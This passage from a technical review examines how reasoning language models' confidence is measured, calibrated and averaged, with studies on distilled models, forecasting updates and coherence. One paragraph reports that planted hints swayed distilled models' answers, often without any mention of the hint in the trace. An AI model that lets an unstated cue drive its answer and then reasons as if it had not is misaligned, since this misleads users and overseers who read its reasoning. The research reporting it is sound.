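These results do not refute the gains in the larger models. Mallappa tested one small model on fairly easy problems, and only 31 MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. Many traces were also shorter than DeepConf's window, so their lowest window was just the average of the whole trace. The statistical effect applies to the lowest window but not to tail confidence, which covers a fixed number of tokens in a long trace and produced DeepConf's best results. Still, ranking traces by length worked at least as well as ranking them by any confidence score in the audit. Fu and colleagues used a plain majority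 vote as their main baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 14-point gain in their distilled model a preference for short traces could have achieved.

### Ranking traces and giving a probability

A DeepConf score is not a probability, even when it ranks traces perfectly. It has no upper limit, and a score of 3.08 does not correspond to any particular chance of being right. The score is meant to rank traces for one question, and doing that well does not make scores comparable across questions. Suppose the right traces for an easy problem score 12 and the wrong ones 11, while those for a hard problem score 9 and 8. The right traces rank first on both problems, but a user who trusted everything above 10 would accept the wrong answers to the easy problem and reject the right answers to the hard one.

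To turn a score $s$ into a probability, a researcher needs a separate set of questions with known answers. *Platt scaling* fits two constants, $a$ and $b$, to these questions:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Kumaran applied Platt scaling to Gemini 3 Flash's confidence scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The formula keeps the answers in the same order when $a$ is positive, so the AUROC remained at 0.55. Platt scaling can make a score with such a low AUROC calibrated on average, but mostly by giving every answer a probability close to the model's overall accuracy.

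### What rescaling can and cannot repair

*Temperature scaling*, which Kadavath and colleagues used to correct models after preference tuning, divides the scores by a single constant, $T$, before the softmax. With $T = 5$, a 99% to 1% split between two options becomes 71% to 29%, and a 99.99% to 0.01% split becomes 86% to 14%. Probabilities close to 1 may therefore still contain usable differences, provided the software has not rounded them all to 1.

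For the four models that answered without reasoning, Kumaran fitted $T$ on questions separate from the test questions and got values between 3.4 and 7.8. After scaling, the models' ECE on the test questions was between 0.019 and 0.071. The best value of $T$ depended on the questions as well as the model. For Gemma 4 it was 7.8 on SimpleQA and 4.5 on MMLU-Pro, so a temperature fitted on one kind of question can leave a model badly calibrated on another.

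When each question has only two options, temperature scaling never changes which of two questions' answers has the higher confidence. With more options it can change the order, though usually not by much. For example, at $T = 2$, a 79% answer drops to 58% if two other options split the remaining probability equally, while a 69% answer drops only to 60% if one other option has all the rest. The reordering depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other options, and in a reasoning model the trace has little effect on that division.

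Rescaling a token probability cannot recover how often traces disagree, because a single trace contains no information about the others. Suppose half of a model's questions are easy, with 95% of traces reaching the right answer, and half are hard, with 55%. Each question has two options, and the model always gives the one it chooses a token probability of 0.99. A temperature of 4.2 reduces this probability to 75%, the model's overall accuracy, for easy and hard questions alike. The method in the last row instead samples many traces per question and uses the share that give the most common answer as the confidence in each trace, which is 95% for the easy questions and 55% for the hard ones.

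| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, one trace | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.50 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |
| Share of traces that agree | 0 | 0.148 | 0.77 |

Temperature scaling removes the calibration error completely, but a user still cannot tell an easy question from a hard one. Sampling makes that distinction, but it requires many full traces per question. It also fails when a model makes the same mistake in every trace, because the traces then agree on a wrong answer and drawing more samples does not reveal the error. A researcher can check how often unanimous answers are right on other questions and lower the confidence given to them accordingly, but this correction applies equally to correct and incorrect unanimous answers.

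## How confidence moves while the model reasons

Once a trace has stated its conclusion, the probability of the answer token reveals little about how settled the answer was earlier. Researchers therefore measure confidence while the trace is being generated to test whether it is more volatile in distilled models than in others. They have found that distilled models finish with a different answer from the one they would have given at the start in 65% of cases, compared with about 25% for instruct models and RL reasoning models. This could mean that the distilled models' confidence is noisy, or that their starting answer was only a guess.

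### Taking a reading partway through

The usual method is the early-stopping probe. On a multiple-choice question it works as follows:

1. The model answers the question normally, and the researcher keeps the whole trace and the final answer.
2. Software splits the trace into steps, usually at blank lines.
3. The researcher gives the model the question again without any trace, adds a phrase that calls for an answer, and records the probability of each option letter.
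4. The researcher repeats this with the first step of the trace in place, then the first two, and so on to the end.

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) used this method on a model distilled for medical questions. It added the phrase "The answer is (" and made at most ten cuts, because the last steps of a trace often only state the conclusion. The study tested whether the model picks an answer first and then writes a justification for it. The readings ruled out this simple account, under which the forced answer should settle as soon as the trace begins and its probability should never dip far.

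The probe takes little compute because the model reads the text only once for each cut and doesn't generate a new trace. But a model trained to answer after a complete trace may respond badly when a researcher interrupts it. A small model, for example, might favour one letter regardless of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), which compared several ways of reading answers early, left the difficult GPQA-Diamond questions out of its analysis of distilled models because the smaller ones showed this kind of collapse.

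Resampling avoids forcing an answer by letting the model finish the trace many times from the same cut. This shows how uncertain the outcome still is, but 20 cuts with 50 completions each would require 1,000 generations per question. Resampling also cannot show whether the model updates badly, because its readings automatically satisfy the martingale condition.

Researchers can also read the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing each token. They train a small classifier to predict the model's final answer from these numbers without interrupting its reasoning. But the classifier may pick up information that doesn't affect the model's answer, or miss information that does.

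### Changed answers in distilled models

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, used the early-stopping probe to compare eight models. Three were instruct models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-8B), two were RL reasoning models (Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B), and three were distilled (R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B). The questions came from five multiple-choice datasets. CSQA and StrategyQA test common sense, MuSR contains puzzles set in short stories, LSAT comes from the American law school admission test, and GPQA covers graduate-level science. The team mainly chose datasets on which earlier research had found that step-by-step reasoning helped little.

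For each trace they recorded

$$c_i = p(A_f \mid P, r_1, \dots, r_i)$$

where $A_f$ is the answer the model eventually gave, $P$ the prompt, and $r_1$ to $r_i$ the first $i$ steps. The starting value $c_0$ is the probability of that answer before any reasoning.

On average across models and datasets, the distilled models changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruct models and 24% for the RL reasoning models. The distilled models often moved from a wrong answer to the right one. The RL reasoning models changed their answer about as often as the instruct models, but corrected mistakes more often.

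The distilled models also started with less confidence in any one option. The table gives the average entropy of the first reading, on a scale from 0 (one option has all the probability) to 1 (all options are equally likely).

| Dataset | Distilled | Instruct | RL reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| GPQA | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| LSAT | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| MuSR | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
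| StrategyQA | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.72 |

In the instruct models, confidence in the final answer usually stayed flat throughout the trace, except on hard tests such as GPQA. Qwen3-32B behaved similarly, while QwQ-32B's confidence shifted more, even when its answer stayed the same. In the distilled models, confidence clearly rose, and much of the rise often came in a sharp jump near the end, frequently at the last step.

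Lewis-Lim and colleagues think the late jump in confidence shows that the model needed the entire trace to reach its answer. But the last step of a trace often states the conclusion, which would produce the same jump whether or not the earlier steps mattered. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with swapped traces, the trace's influence on the answer also rose sharply near the end.

The team also planted misleading hints in the prompts, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. In the two smaller distilled models, confidence in the suggested option climbed during the trace, often without any mention of the hint. In the RL reasoning models, confidence in that option was high from the start.

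### Noise or a poor first reading

The accuracy of distilled models' first answers suggests that those answers contain no information, which noisier confidence alone would not explain. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the trace for three 32-billion-parameter models.

| Test | Instruct | R1-Distill | QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 87, 86 | 19, 86 | 84, 87 |
| StrategyQA | 69, 78 | 47, 78 | 73, 81 |
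| MuSR, team allocation | 58, 56 | 22, 89 | 61, 75 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 64, 64 | 61, 69 | 65, 71 |
| MuSR, object placement | 53, 56 | 53, 54 | 46, 50 |
| LSAT, analytical reasoning | 34, 36 | 37, 80 | 40, 93 |
| LSAT, logical reasoning | 85, 83 | 79, 85 | 86, 92 |
| LSAT, reading comprehension | 87, 82 | 86, 86 | 85, 90 |
| GPQA | 36, 47 | 38, 61 | 40, 64 |

On the analytical questions of the LSAT, all three models started with low accuracy, and both reasoning models then improved by more than 40 points. Models can be expected to change their answers on these puzzles, which require working out. QwQ must have changed its answer on at least 53% of them, even though RL reasoning models have a low average rate of answer changes.

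On CSQA, by contrast, the first measurement probably failed to elicit answers the distilled model could have given. Its initial 19% is no better than chance, since each question has five options. Yet the instruct model, trained from the same base model, answered 87% correctly without a trace, and the distilled model reached 86% after reasoning. The distilled model also scored 86% on LSAT reading comprehension without a trace, so it is hard to believe that it needs long reasoning to answer everyday questions.

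The two smaller distilled models started near chance on almost every test. A random first answer will differ from the final answer about half the time on yes-or-no questions and 80% of the time on questions with five options. Random first answers alone could therefore make the first and final answers differ close to 65% of the time.

The entropies support this explanation for CSQA. A calibrated model that knew nothing about the answer would give each option 20%, for an entropy of 1. The three distilled models averaged 0.59, which a model would get, for example, by giving one option 73% and splitting the rest equally. Each was right only 19% or 20% of the time, so their forced answers were much too confident. A preference for certain letters would have this effect, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues do not report which letters the models chose.

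Reasoning training does not always cause this failure, since QwQ also learned to write long traces and started at 84% on CSQA. The starting checkpoints may matter, because none of the three distilled models began as an instruct model and they may have had less practice at answering directly. The prompt may matter too. In Chen and colleagues' tests of seven reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was the most accurate on one dataset before it read a trace.

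But some of the dependence on the trace is real. *Reasoning Theater* used a classifier to read the activations of the R1-Distill models on general-knowledge questions. For the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the classifier's accuracy stayed flat for much of the trace and rose late. For the 1.5B model, it started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half. For the full DeepSeek-R1, it was high almost from the start, perhaps partly because that model has 671 billion parameters and probably knows more of the answers without reasoning. This method does not force an answer, so lack of practice at answering early cannot explain the late rise in the distilled models.

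*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found that small changes to the distilled R1 models' internal activations for the reasoning text could flip the final answer. The answer therefore depends causally on the reasoning, but the experiment does not measure how often the answer would vary in ordinary use.

Comparing a model's first and last answers is a poor way to measure volatility. The comparison registers a single move from a guess to the right answer but misses repeated switches from A to B and back. Averaging the confidence curves of many traces, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues did, also hides swings that occur at different points in different traces.

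Counting brief reversals is a better way to measure how noisy a model's confidence is. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forced models to answer at successive steps and counted how often the answer changed and then changed back within a few steps. It found about three such reversals per trace in all the models it evaluated, on both multiple-choice and numerical questions. A few reversals in a distilled model's trace would therefore not distinguish it from other models. The count also ignores how far confidence moves, so a drop from 51% to 49% and back counts the same as one from 95% to 5% and back.

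### Traces whose uncertainty falls steadily

A study from March 2026 suggested that such reversals could warn of wrong answers. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, cut each trace after every step and sampled five continuations of up to 150 tokens. The entropy of the five answers at step $k$ is

$$H_k = -\sum_a \hat p_k(a) \log \hat p_k(a)$$

where $\hat p_k(a)$ is the share of continuations that gave answer $a$. If all five agree, the entropy is 0. A split of four to one gives 0.50, and five different answers give 1.61. Zhao called a trace *monotone* if the entropy never rose by more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

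Zhao tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Monotone traces, in which entropy fell at every step, were right 68.8% of the time, and the others 46.8%. The total fall in entropy from start to finish did not predict correctness. On the full set of 1,319 problems, monotone traces were right 93.2% of the time and the others 81.7%. On the harder MATH-500, the accuracies were 63.7% and 30.4%.

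The smaller experiment is less reliable than the full runs. The 300 problems were a random sample of the full GSM8K test set, but the model solved 63% of the sample and about 89.5% of the full set. Chance cannot explain a difference this large, so the two experiments probably differed in some way that Zhao does not describe.

*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, September 2026) reports a reproduction with four models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Cochran registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main runs. The table shows how many readings a typical trace produced, what share of traces were monotone, and how much more accurate the monotone traces were than the rest.

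| Model | Test | Median readings | Monotone traces | Accuracy difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 5 | 56.3% | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 7 | 14.6% | 27.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 3 | 69.3% | 20.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 7 | 30.2% | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 5 | 51.1% | 21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 8 | 15.7% | 21.9 |
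| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 8 | 1.3% | 48.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 9 | 0.6% | 10.0 |

The main result held for all three instruct models, but the claim that the total fall in entropy doesn't matter held only in some settings. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the correlation between the total fall in entropy and correctness was −0.02 on GSM8K but 0.41 on MATH-500.

In the distilled model, only 17 of 1,319 GSM8K traces and 3 of 500 MATH-500 traces were monotone. These low counts could reflect volatile confidence, but also longer traces, which give the entropy more chances to rise. If each step has the same independent chance $q$ of a rise, a trace with $n$ steps between readings is monotone with probability $(1-q)^n$. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, where a typical trace has four such steps, 56.3% of traces were monotone, which implies a $q$ of about 13%. With seven steps, as in the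 distilled model, the same $q$ would make 37% of traces monotone. The distilled model's observed rate on GSM8K was 1.3%, which would require a $q$ of about 46%. This calculation is rough because steps are not really independent, but it suggests that the number of readings accounts for only part of the difference between the two models.

Some of the rest could come from having just five samples. If 90% of a model's continuations give one answer and 10% another at every step, all five samples will agree only 59% of the time, and the measured entropy will rise at about 27% of the steps even though the true distribution never changes. Once a model settles on an answer, nearly all its continuations agree and these accidental rises become rare, so a model that settles early will have fewer of them than one that stays undecided until late in the trace.

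The measurement also worked poorly for the distilled model. Its recorded accuracy on GSM8K was 34.0%, far below what it can do. Cochran attributes this to a 600-token limit on each trace, but in a preliminary sample of 50 problems, only 18% of the model's GSM8K traces exceeded that limit, too few to explain the low score. The 150-token limit on each continuation probably contributed. If a continuation stops in the middle of a calculation, the software records the last number in it as the answer. Five continuations that stop at different points can then give five different recorded answers, and a high entropy, even if all five would have reached the same answer if allowed to finish.

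Cochran limited each trace to eight steps, so everything after the seventh break went into a single final step. Most distilled traces reached or nearly reached this limit, so many of their readings may come from early in the reasoning.

For these reasons, Cochran declines to draw conclusions about distilled models in general. The study tested only one, and the planned comparison of its accuracy difference with that of the instruct models rested on 17 traces for one test and 3 for the other, with results of opposite signs. A longer limit would not fully solve the problem, since 22% of the distilled model's traces on a sample of MATH-500 problems were still unfinished after 4,096 tokens.

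The number of rises predicted errors in all four models on both tests, but only weakly in the distilled model, where its AUROC was 0.56 on GSM8K and 0.60 on MATH-500. The entropy of the last reading did much better, at 0.81 and 0.79. These two figures are somewhat inflated, because the same five samples determined both the entropy and the answer that Cochran marked right or wrong. In a check on 100 problems with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, marking the trace's own answer instead reduced the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.70. Even so, the model's uncertainty at the end appears to predict errors better than the number of times its uncertainty rose.

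### Beliefs that move too predictably

A model's confidence can also break the rules of good updating by moving too steadily in one direction. He and colleagues call this *belief entrenchment*, and their Martingale Score measures it on open-ended questions, where there are no option letters to read. They fit the line

$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the probability before a step of reasoning, $\Delta b$ the change, and $\epsilon$ the error. The score is the slope $\beta_1$. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones. With a slope of 0.05 per step, two claims that start 40 points apart would be about 51 points apart after five steps.

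The team tested six models on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on decisions about whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper. The models reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, with one of three system prompts. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 settings with step-by-step reasoning. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. In forecasting, settings with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores.

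DeepSeek-R1, an RL reasoning model, showed significantly less entrenchment than the other models. With no system prompt, it scored 0.021 on forecasts, 0.050 on opinions and 0.068 on paper decisions. DeepSeek-V3, the instruct model from the same base, scored 0.034, 0.116 and 0.103. The study did not include any distilled models or examine RL reasoning systematically.

Random error in the readings would normally push the slope below zero, so it cannot explain the positive scores, but the way the team obtained the probabilities could. They gave a separate judge model, usually GPT-4o, the question and the list of reasoning steps, and asked for its own probability before the first step and after each one. The starting probability is therefore the judge's estimate, which may differ from that of the model under test. A positive score means that the reasoning tended to move the judge's probability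 further in the direction it already leaned.

The judge also received all the steps at once and was told to use only the earlier ones for each reading. Suppose its readings should start at 50% on every question and finish at either 80% or 20%. If the later steps influence its first reading, it might start at 56% when it will finish at 80%, and at 44% when it will finish at 20%. Higher starting values would then predict further rises, and the score would be positive even if the reasoning contained no bias. The judge's ratings agreed well with those of other models and two people, but this does not rule out the error, because the other raters did the task in the same way. Showing the judge one step at a time would prevent later steps from influencing its readings.

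### What an excess-movement test would need

The excess-movement test, which compares squared changes in probability with the fall in uncertainty, would measure volatility more directly than any of these studies does. No published study appears to have run it on confidence readings taken within a distilled model's traces. Akke and colleagues applied it to language models choosing biochemical experiments. They had a judge model estimate probabilities from each reasoning trace, but they measured movement from one round of experiments to the next, with new data arriving between rounds. The largest change came when the models first received data.

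A test within traces would need the probability of every option at each cut, because following only the final answer gives the wrong result. Suppose four options stay at 25% each until the last step, when one of them jumps to 100%. A claim fixed in advance, such as "the answer is B", goes to 1 a quarter of the time and to 0 otherwise. Its expected squared movement is

$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875$$

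which equals the initial uncertainty, $0.25 \times 0.75$. The late jump is therefore compatible with perfect updating. But a researcher who follows only the option that wins will see a squared movement of $0.75^2$, or 0.5625, every time. That is three times the fall in uncertainty. Running the test on the confidence curves that Lewis-Lim and colleagues published would make even a perfect reasoner appear too volatile.

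The researcher would also have to check that the readings are informative at each cut. If a model starts with an unjustified 73% confidence in a favourite answer letter and later abandons it, the test will count the correction as excess movement. This would probably be the main influence on the distilled models' results on CSQA. Comparing forced answers with the correct ones at every cut would show where the readings become informative. Adding the correct answer as a last step would catch traces that end in unjustified certainty.

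Finally, the two models should have the same number of cuts per trace, since errors in the readings add movement at each cut. R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct would be a good pair to compare. The distilled model started from the instruct model, so both have been trained to answer directly, and a difference in their excess movement would be easier to attribute to the traces.

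## Probabilities for outside events, asked repeatedly and after news

A model's reasoning trace cannot affect who wins an election, so if the model gives a candidate 80% on one run and 60% on the next, the difference is trace noise. By the variance identity, this noise adds its full variance to the expected Brier score. Forecasting questions are therefore a cleaner test of "sharper but noisier" than exam questions, on which a model's confidence may differ between runs because its answers differ. The closest experiment to this test compared distilled and instruct models before and after news, but it took only one reading at each point, so it cannot separate noise from the response to the news.

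### Forecasts before and after a news story

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Assessing Large Language Models in Updating Their Forecasts with New Information*, built a test called EvolveCast from yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The site combines its users' probabilities into a community prediction, which changes over time. The team kept questions with at least 100 forecasts. They used new user comments to find moments when news had arrived. For each comment, they searched for articles from the week before and kept the one most similar to the comment. This produced 1,613 pairs of a question and an article, with some questions appearing more than once.

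They tested R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, each against an instruct model of the same size from the Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 family. The pairs are only roughly matched, because the two distilled Qwen models started from mathematics models. Each model answered every question twice. The first prompt gave the date the question opened, and the second gave the article's date, title and headline. For stated confidence, the model chose a score from 1 to 10, which the team converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

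Yuan and colleagues labelled each change as up, down or still, and checked whether the model's label matched the community prediction's. They also calculated the average squared difference between the two changes. The table gives the results for stated confidence.

| Pair | Same direction, instruct | Same direction, distilled | Squared difference, instruct | Squared difference, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
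| Qwen, 1.5B | 23.7% | 25.3% | 0.0262 | 0.0258 |
| Qwen, 7B | 26.0% | 35.3% | 0.0256 | 0.0232 |
| Llama, 8B | 22.0% | 33.6% | 0.0267 | 0.0237 |

The distilled model did better in every pair, but four of the six models matched less often than the 33% expected from choosing among the three labels at random, and the other two were barely better than that. All six models were further from the community prediction after the news than before it.

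The scoring rule may account for some of this poor agreement. For stated confidence, the rule counted any human change, however small, as up or down. If the community moved from 40% to 42%, a model had to move up as well, but the smallest step on a ten-point scale is about 10 percentage points. A model that correctly judged the news to be worth 2 percentage points would usually have repeated its earlier score, and the rule would have marked it wrong.

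### The size of the updates

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models' updates are often too small. They give an illustrative example in which a news story moves human forecasters from 55% to 70% and a model from 55% to 60%, but they report neither the average size of the models' updates nor their spread. The squared differences don't show whether an update was too small or too large, because they count a 15-point error the same in either direction.

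If a model never changed its forecast, its squared difference would equal the average squared change in the community prediction. All the models had squared differences between 0.023 and 0.027, with both stated and token-level confidence. This narrow range hints that the models hardly changed their forecasts and that most of the difference came from changes in the community prediction. But this remains a guess without knowing the size of those changes.

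A different prompt asked the models directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The 7B and 8B distilled models mostly chose "still", while the 1.5B model often chose "up" when the community had moved down or stayed put. Yuan and colleagues conclude from this that smaller models "tend to be noisy and overreact", while larger ones are conservative. But the team gave this prompt only to the distilled models, so the result concerns model size and can't show the effect of distillation. Often choosing "up" is also a bias that could be stable from run to run, so it doesn't show that the model is noisy.

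With the direct prompt, agreement rose to 35% for the 1.5B model, 47% for the 7B and 49% for the 8B. Noise may be part of the reason, since the direct prompt asks a single question about direction, while the usual method subtracts one reading from another, which doubles the noise variance. Suppose each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the news justifies a rise of 5 points. The difference between the two readings then has a standard deviation of about 14 points and is negative 36% of the time.

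### Human forecasts as the yardstick

The team scored the models against the community prediction instead of the eventual outcomes. This helps because one outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast should have risen by 5 points or by 10 on a particular day. But the score measures agreement with other forecasters rather than accuracy, so a model would score worse if the crowd overreacted to a headline and it did not.

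The community prediction also reflected everything that had happened since the question opened, while the model was given one headline, so a smaller update could have been correct. When the team gave the distilled models all the earlier news items as well, agreement fell from 35% to 32% for the 7B model and from 34% to 30% for the 8B. With the extra news, both models more often changed their forecasts when the community prediction had stayed still, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models "appear to accumulate noise". But a model with no random variation could make the same mistake by overreacting to the extra headlines. Putting the current human forecast in the prompt did not help these two models either. Simply repeating that number would have matched the community far more often, so they must have made little use of it.

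Before comparing the forecasts, Yuan and colleagues converted the community's probability $P$ to

$$h = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\log_2(2P)}}$$

This leaves 50% unchanged but turns 100% into 73%. For example, a human rise from 55% to 70% becomes a rise from 53% to 62%. Even a model that tracked the community perfectly would have a squared difference above zero. For probabilities above 50%, the models' updates also look larger relative to the human ones than they were. The paper defines $P$ as the probability of the correct outcome, but the model's reading as the probability of "Yes". On questions that resolved "No", the two would move in opposite directions unless the team reversed one of them, which the paper does not mention.

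The token-level results are even harder to interpret. The model answered "Yes" or "No", and the team averaged the probabilities of the tokens in its output. That average measures how predictable the text was, regardless of the answer. A model could switch from "No" to "Yes", reversing its forecast, while the average stayed at 0.98. Yet for all six models, agreement with the community was within one percentage point of the stated-confidence result. It is hard to explain why such different measures would match so closely, so the token-level results do little to confirm the others.

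A length limit may have especially affected the distilled models. Yuan and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens for an answer with stated confidence, while the general examples in the R1-Distill training set averaged about 1,400, so many traces probably ended before the model gave a score. They assigned the lowest possible score to outputs without a valid answer. If this means the lowest confidence, a model that was cut off when asked before the news but finished when asked after it would show a large rise in confidence. They don't report how often this happened, so even the distilled models' modest advantage in direction is uncertain.

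### How much repeated answers vary

Measuring trace noise requires several answers to the same question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, collected them in a way that shows where the variation comes from. They asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average response. Each task had 30 cases. For each case, they sampled five passages of reasoning without asking the model for a number, then sampled five probabilities after each passage.

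The total variance for a case has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(p) = \text{Var}(\bar p_r) + E[\text{Var}(p \mid r)]$$

Here $\bar p_r$ is the average probability the model states after the passage $r$. The first part of the variance comes from differences between passages, and the second from variation among answers that follow the same passage. Each part was typically about half of the total, so the reasoning a model happens to write affects the probability it states. This effect would not matter to a user if the total variance were very small.

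Smolin and Wilder also examined how well a single stated probability predicts a model's other answers. They gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases of each kind. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at certain odds. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that assigned each case one number, the degree of belief that best explained the answers. For the best language models, one stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as a belief inferred from all the remaining answers, measured by how much better than chance each ranked the cases. In weaker models, a single probability was much less informative.

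The strongest models' stated probabilities cannot be mostly noise, because one of them predicts so many other answers. But the measure depends on how the cases rank, so small errors don't affect it much. When the cases range from 5% to 95%, an error of 5 points would seldom change which of two cases ranks higher.

In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, the same 210 questions 30 times. For one question, the models read that a bike's tyre was flat and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that the owner pumped air into it. Between 25 and 30 people also answered each question. The models rarely gave answers near the middle of the scale, and their repeated answers almost always varied less than the answers of different people.

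The team measured variation by differential entropy, which can miss the kind of noise that matters most here, so this result could look like sharpness with little noise even if the model's answers were noisy. If people's answers spread evenly over a 30-point range, their entropy is $\ln 30$, or 3.4, and their standard deviation is about 9 points. If half of a model's answers lie within a 4-point range around 5 and the other half within a 4-point range around 95, their entropy is only $\ln 8$, or 2.1, but their standard deviation is 45 points. The people vary more by entropy, but the model is far noisier by variance, which determines how much noise worsens the Brier score. Kamath and colleagues chose entropy partly because it does not treat two tight clusters as a wide spread. That is reasonable for comparing opinions, but a study of trace noise should report the variance.

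The answers near 0 and 100 are not necessarily overconfident either, because the questions describe imaginary situations, with no outcomes to check the answers against. People gave more answers in the middle of the scale, but that alone does not make their answers better calibrated.

Kamath and colleagues also compared low and high settings for reasoning effort on 30 of the questions. The median answer did not change significantly on any question for any model. With 30 questions, small shifts could have gone undetected, and the median does not measure the spread of answers. The result suggests that a longer trace has little effect on a model's typical answer for everyday judgments of this kind.

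None of these studies compares the spread of repeated answers across distilled, RL and instruct models, which would directly test whether distilled models are noisier.

### What averaging removes

Whatever the amount of trace noise, averaging $k$ independent traces divides its variance by $k$. Let $q$ be the true chance of an event, $b$ the difference between $q$ and the model's average over all its possible traces, and $\sigma^2$ the variance between traces. The expected Brier score is then

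$$E[\text{Brier}] = q(1-q) + b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

The first term is the unpredictability of the event, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the error that all the traces share, which averaging more traces does not reduce.

Take an event with a 40% chance and a model whose traces average 55%, with a standard deviation of 20 points:

| Traces averaged | Shared error, $b^2$ | Noise, $\sigma^2/k$ | Expected Brier score |
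|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0225 | 0.0400 | 0.303 |
| 5 | 0.0225 | 0.0080 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 0.0225 | 0.0040 | 0.267 |
| no limit | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.263 |

Averaging the forecasts from ten traces removes 90% of the noise. But however many traces are averaged, the model does worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25, because its forecasts are 15 percentage points too high on average.

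The traces must also be independent from the start. It is cheaper to write one trace and sample many probabilities from its end, but these all depend on the same reasoning. If half of the variance comes from the reasoning, as in Smolin and Wilder's results, 25 answers give very different benefits depending on how the user collects them:

| Sampling plan | Noise variance left |
|---|---|
| 1 trace, 1 answer | 100% |
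| 1 trace, 25 answers | 52% |
| 5 traces, 5 answers each | 12% |
| 25 traces, 1 answer each | 4% |

### Contradictions between related forecasts

Researchers usually have to wait for outcomes to find a shared error, but they can find some sooner because the model contradicts itself on related questions. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and a 50% chance that it won't. Someone who sold bets on the two outcomes for 60 and 50 cents, with the winning bet paying $1, would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 either way. Economists call a set of bets that guarantees a profit a *Dutch book*, and a group of forecasts is *coherent* if no such set exists.

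Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models on stock prices. They showed each model 60 past daily returns and asked, in separate sessions, how likely the next return was to fall within each of 14 overlapping ranges. They then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against each model's probabilities. It was 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216.

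For GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar also averaged up to five answers to each question. The guaranteed profit from averaged forecasts is never more than the average profit from the separate sets of forecasts, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But the improvement was modest because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, so most of the incoherence came from errors that the runs shared.

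The answers may be stable partly because of the task. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined. These are 24, 23 and 49 sixtieths, so the model probably counted how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range and miscounted somewhere. A count from the prompt should vary little between traces. A political forecast has no such count to rely on, so 95% identical answers are unlikely to be typical of forecasting in general.

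Irrelevant details in the prompt also caused errors. The researchers added short notes from the person asking, such as a remark that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made the forecasts less coherent, in the worst cases about tenfold. Averaging would probably not remove these errors, because every trace comes after the same note and shares any bias it introduces. Asking about all 14 ranges in one prompt, however, removed nearly all of the incoherence.

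In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar benefit from asking questions about political, economic, technological and social events together. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 30 groups of related questions. When they asked the questions in separate chats, the answers to more than half of the groups broke the rules of probability for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini, and Gemma's answers broke the rules in only one group.

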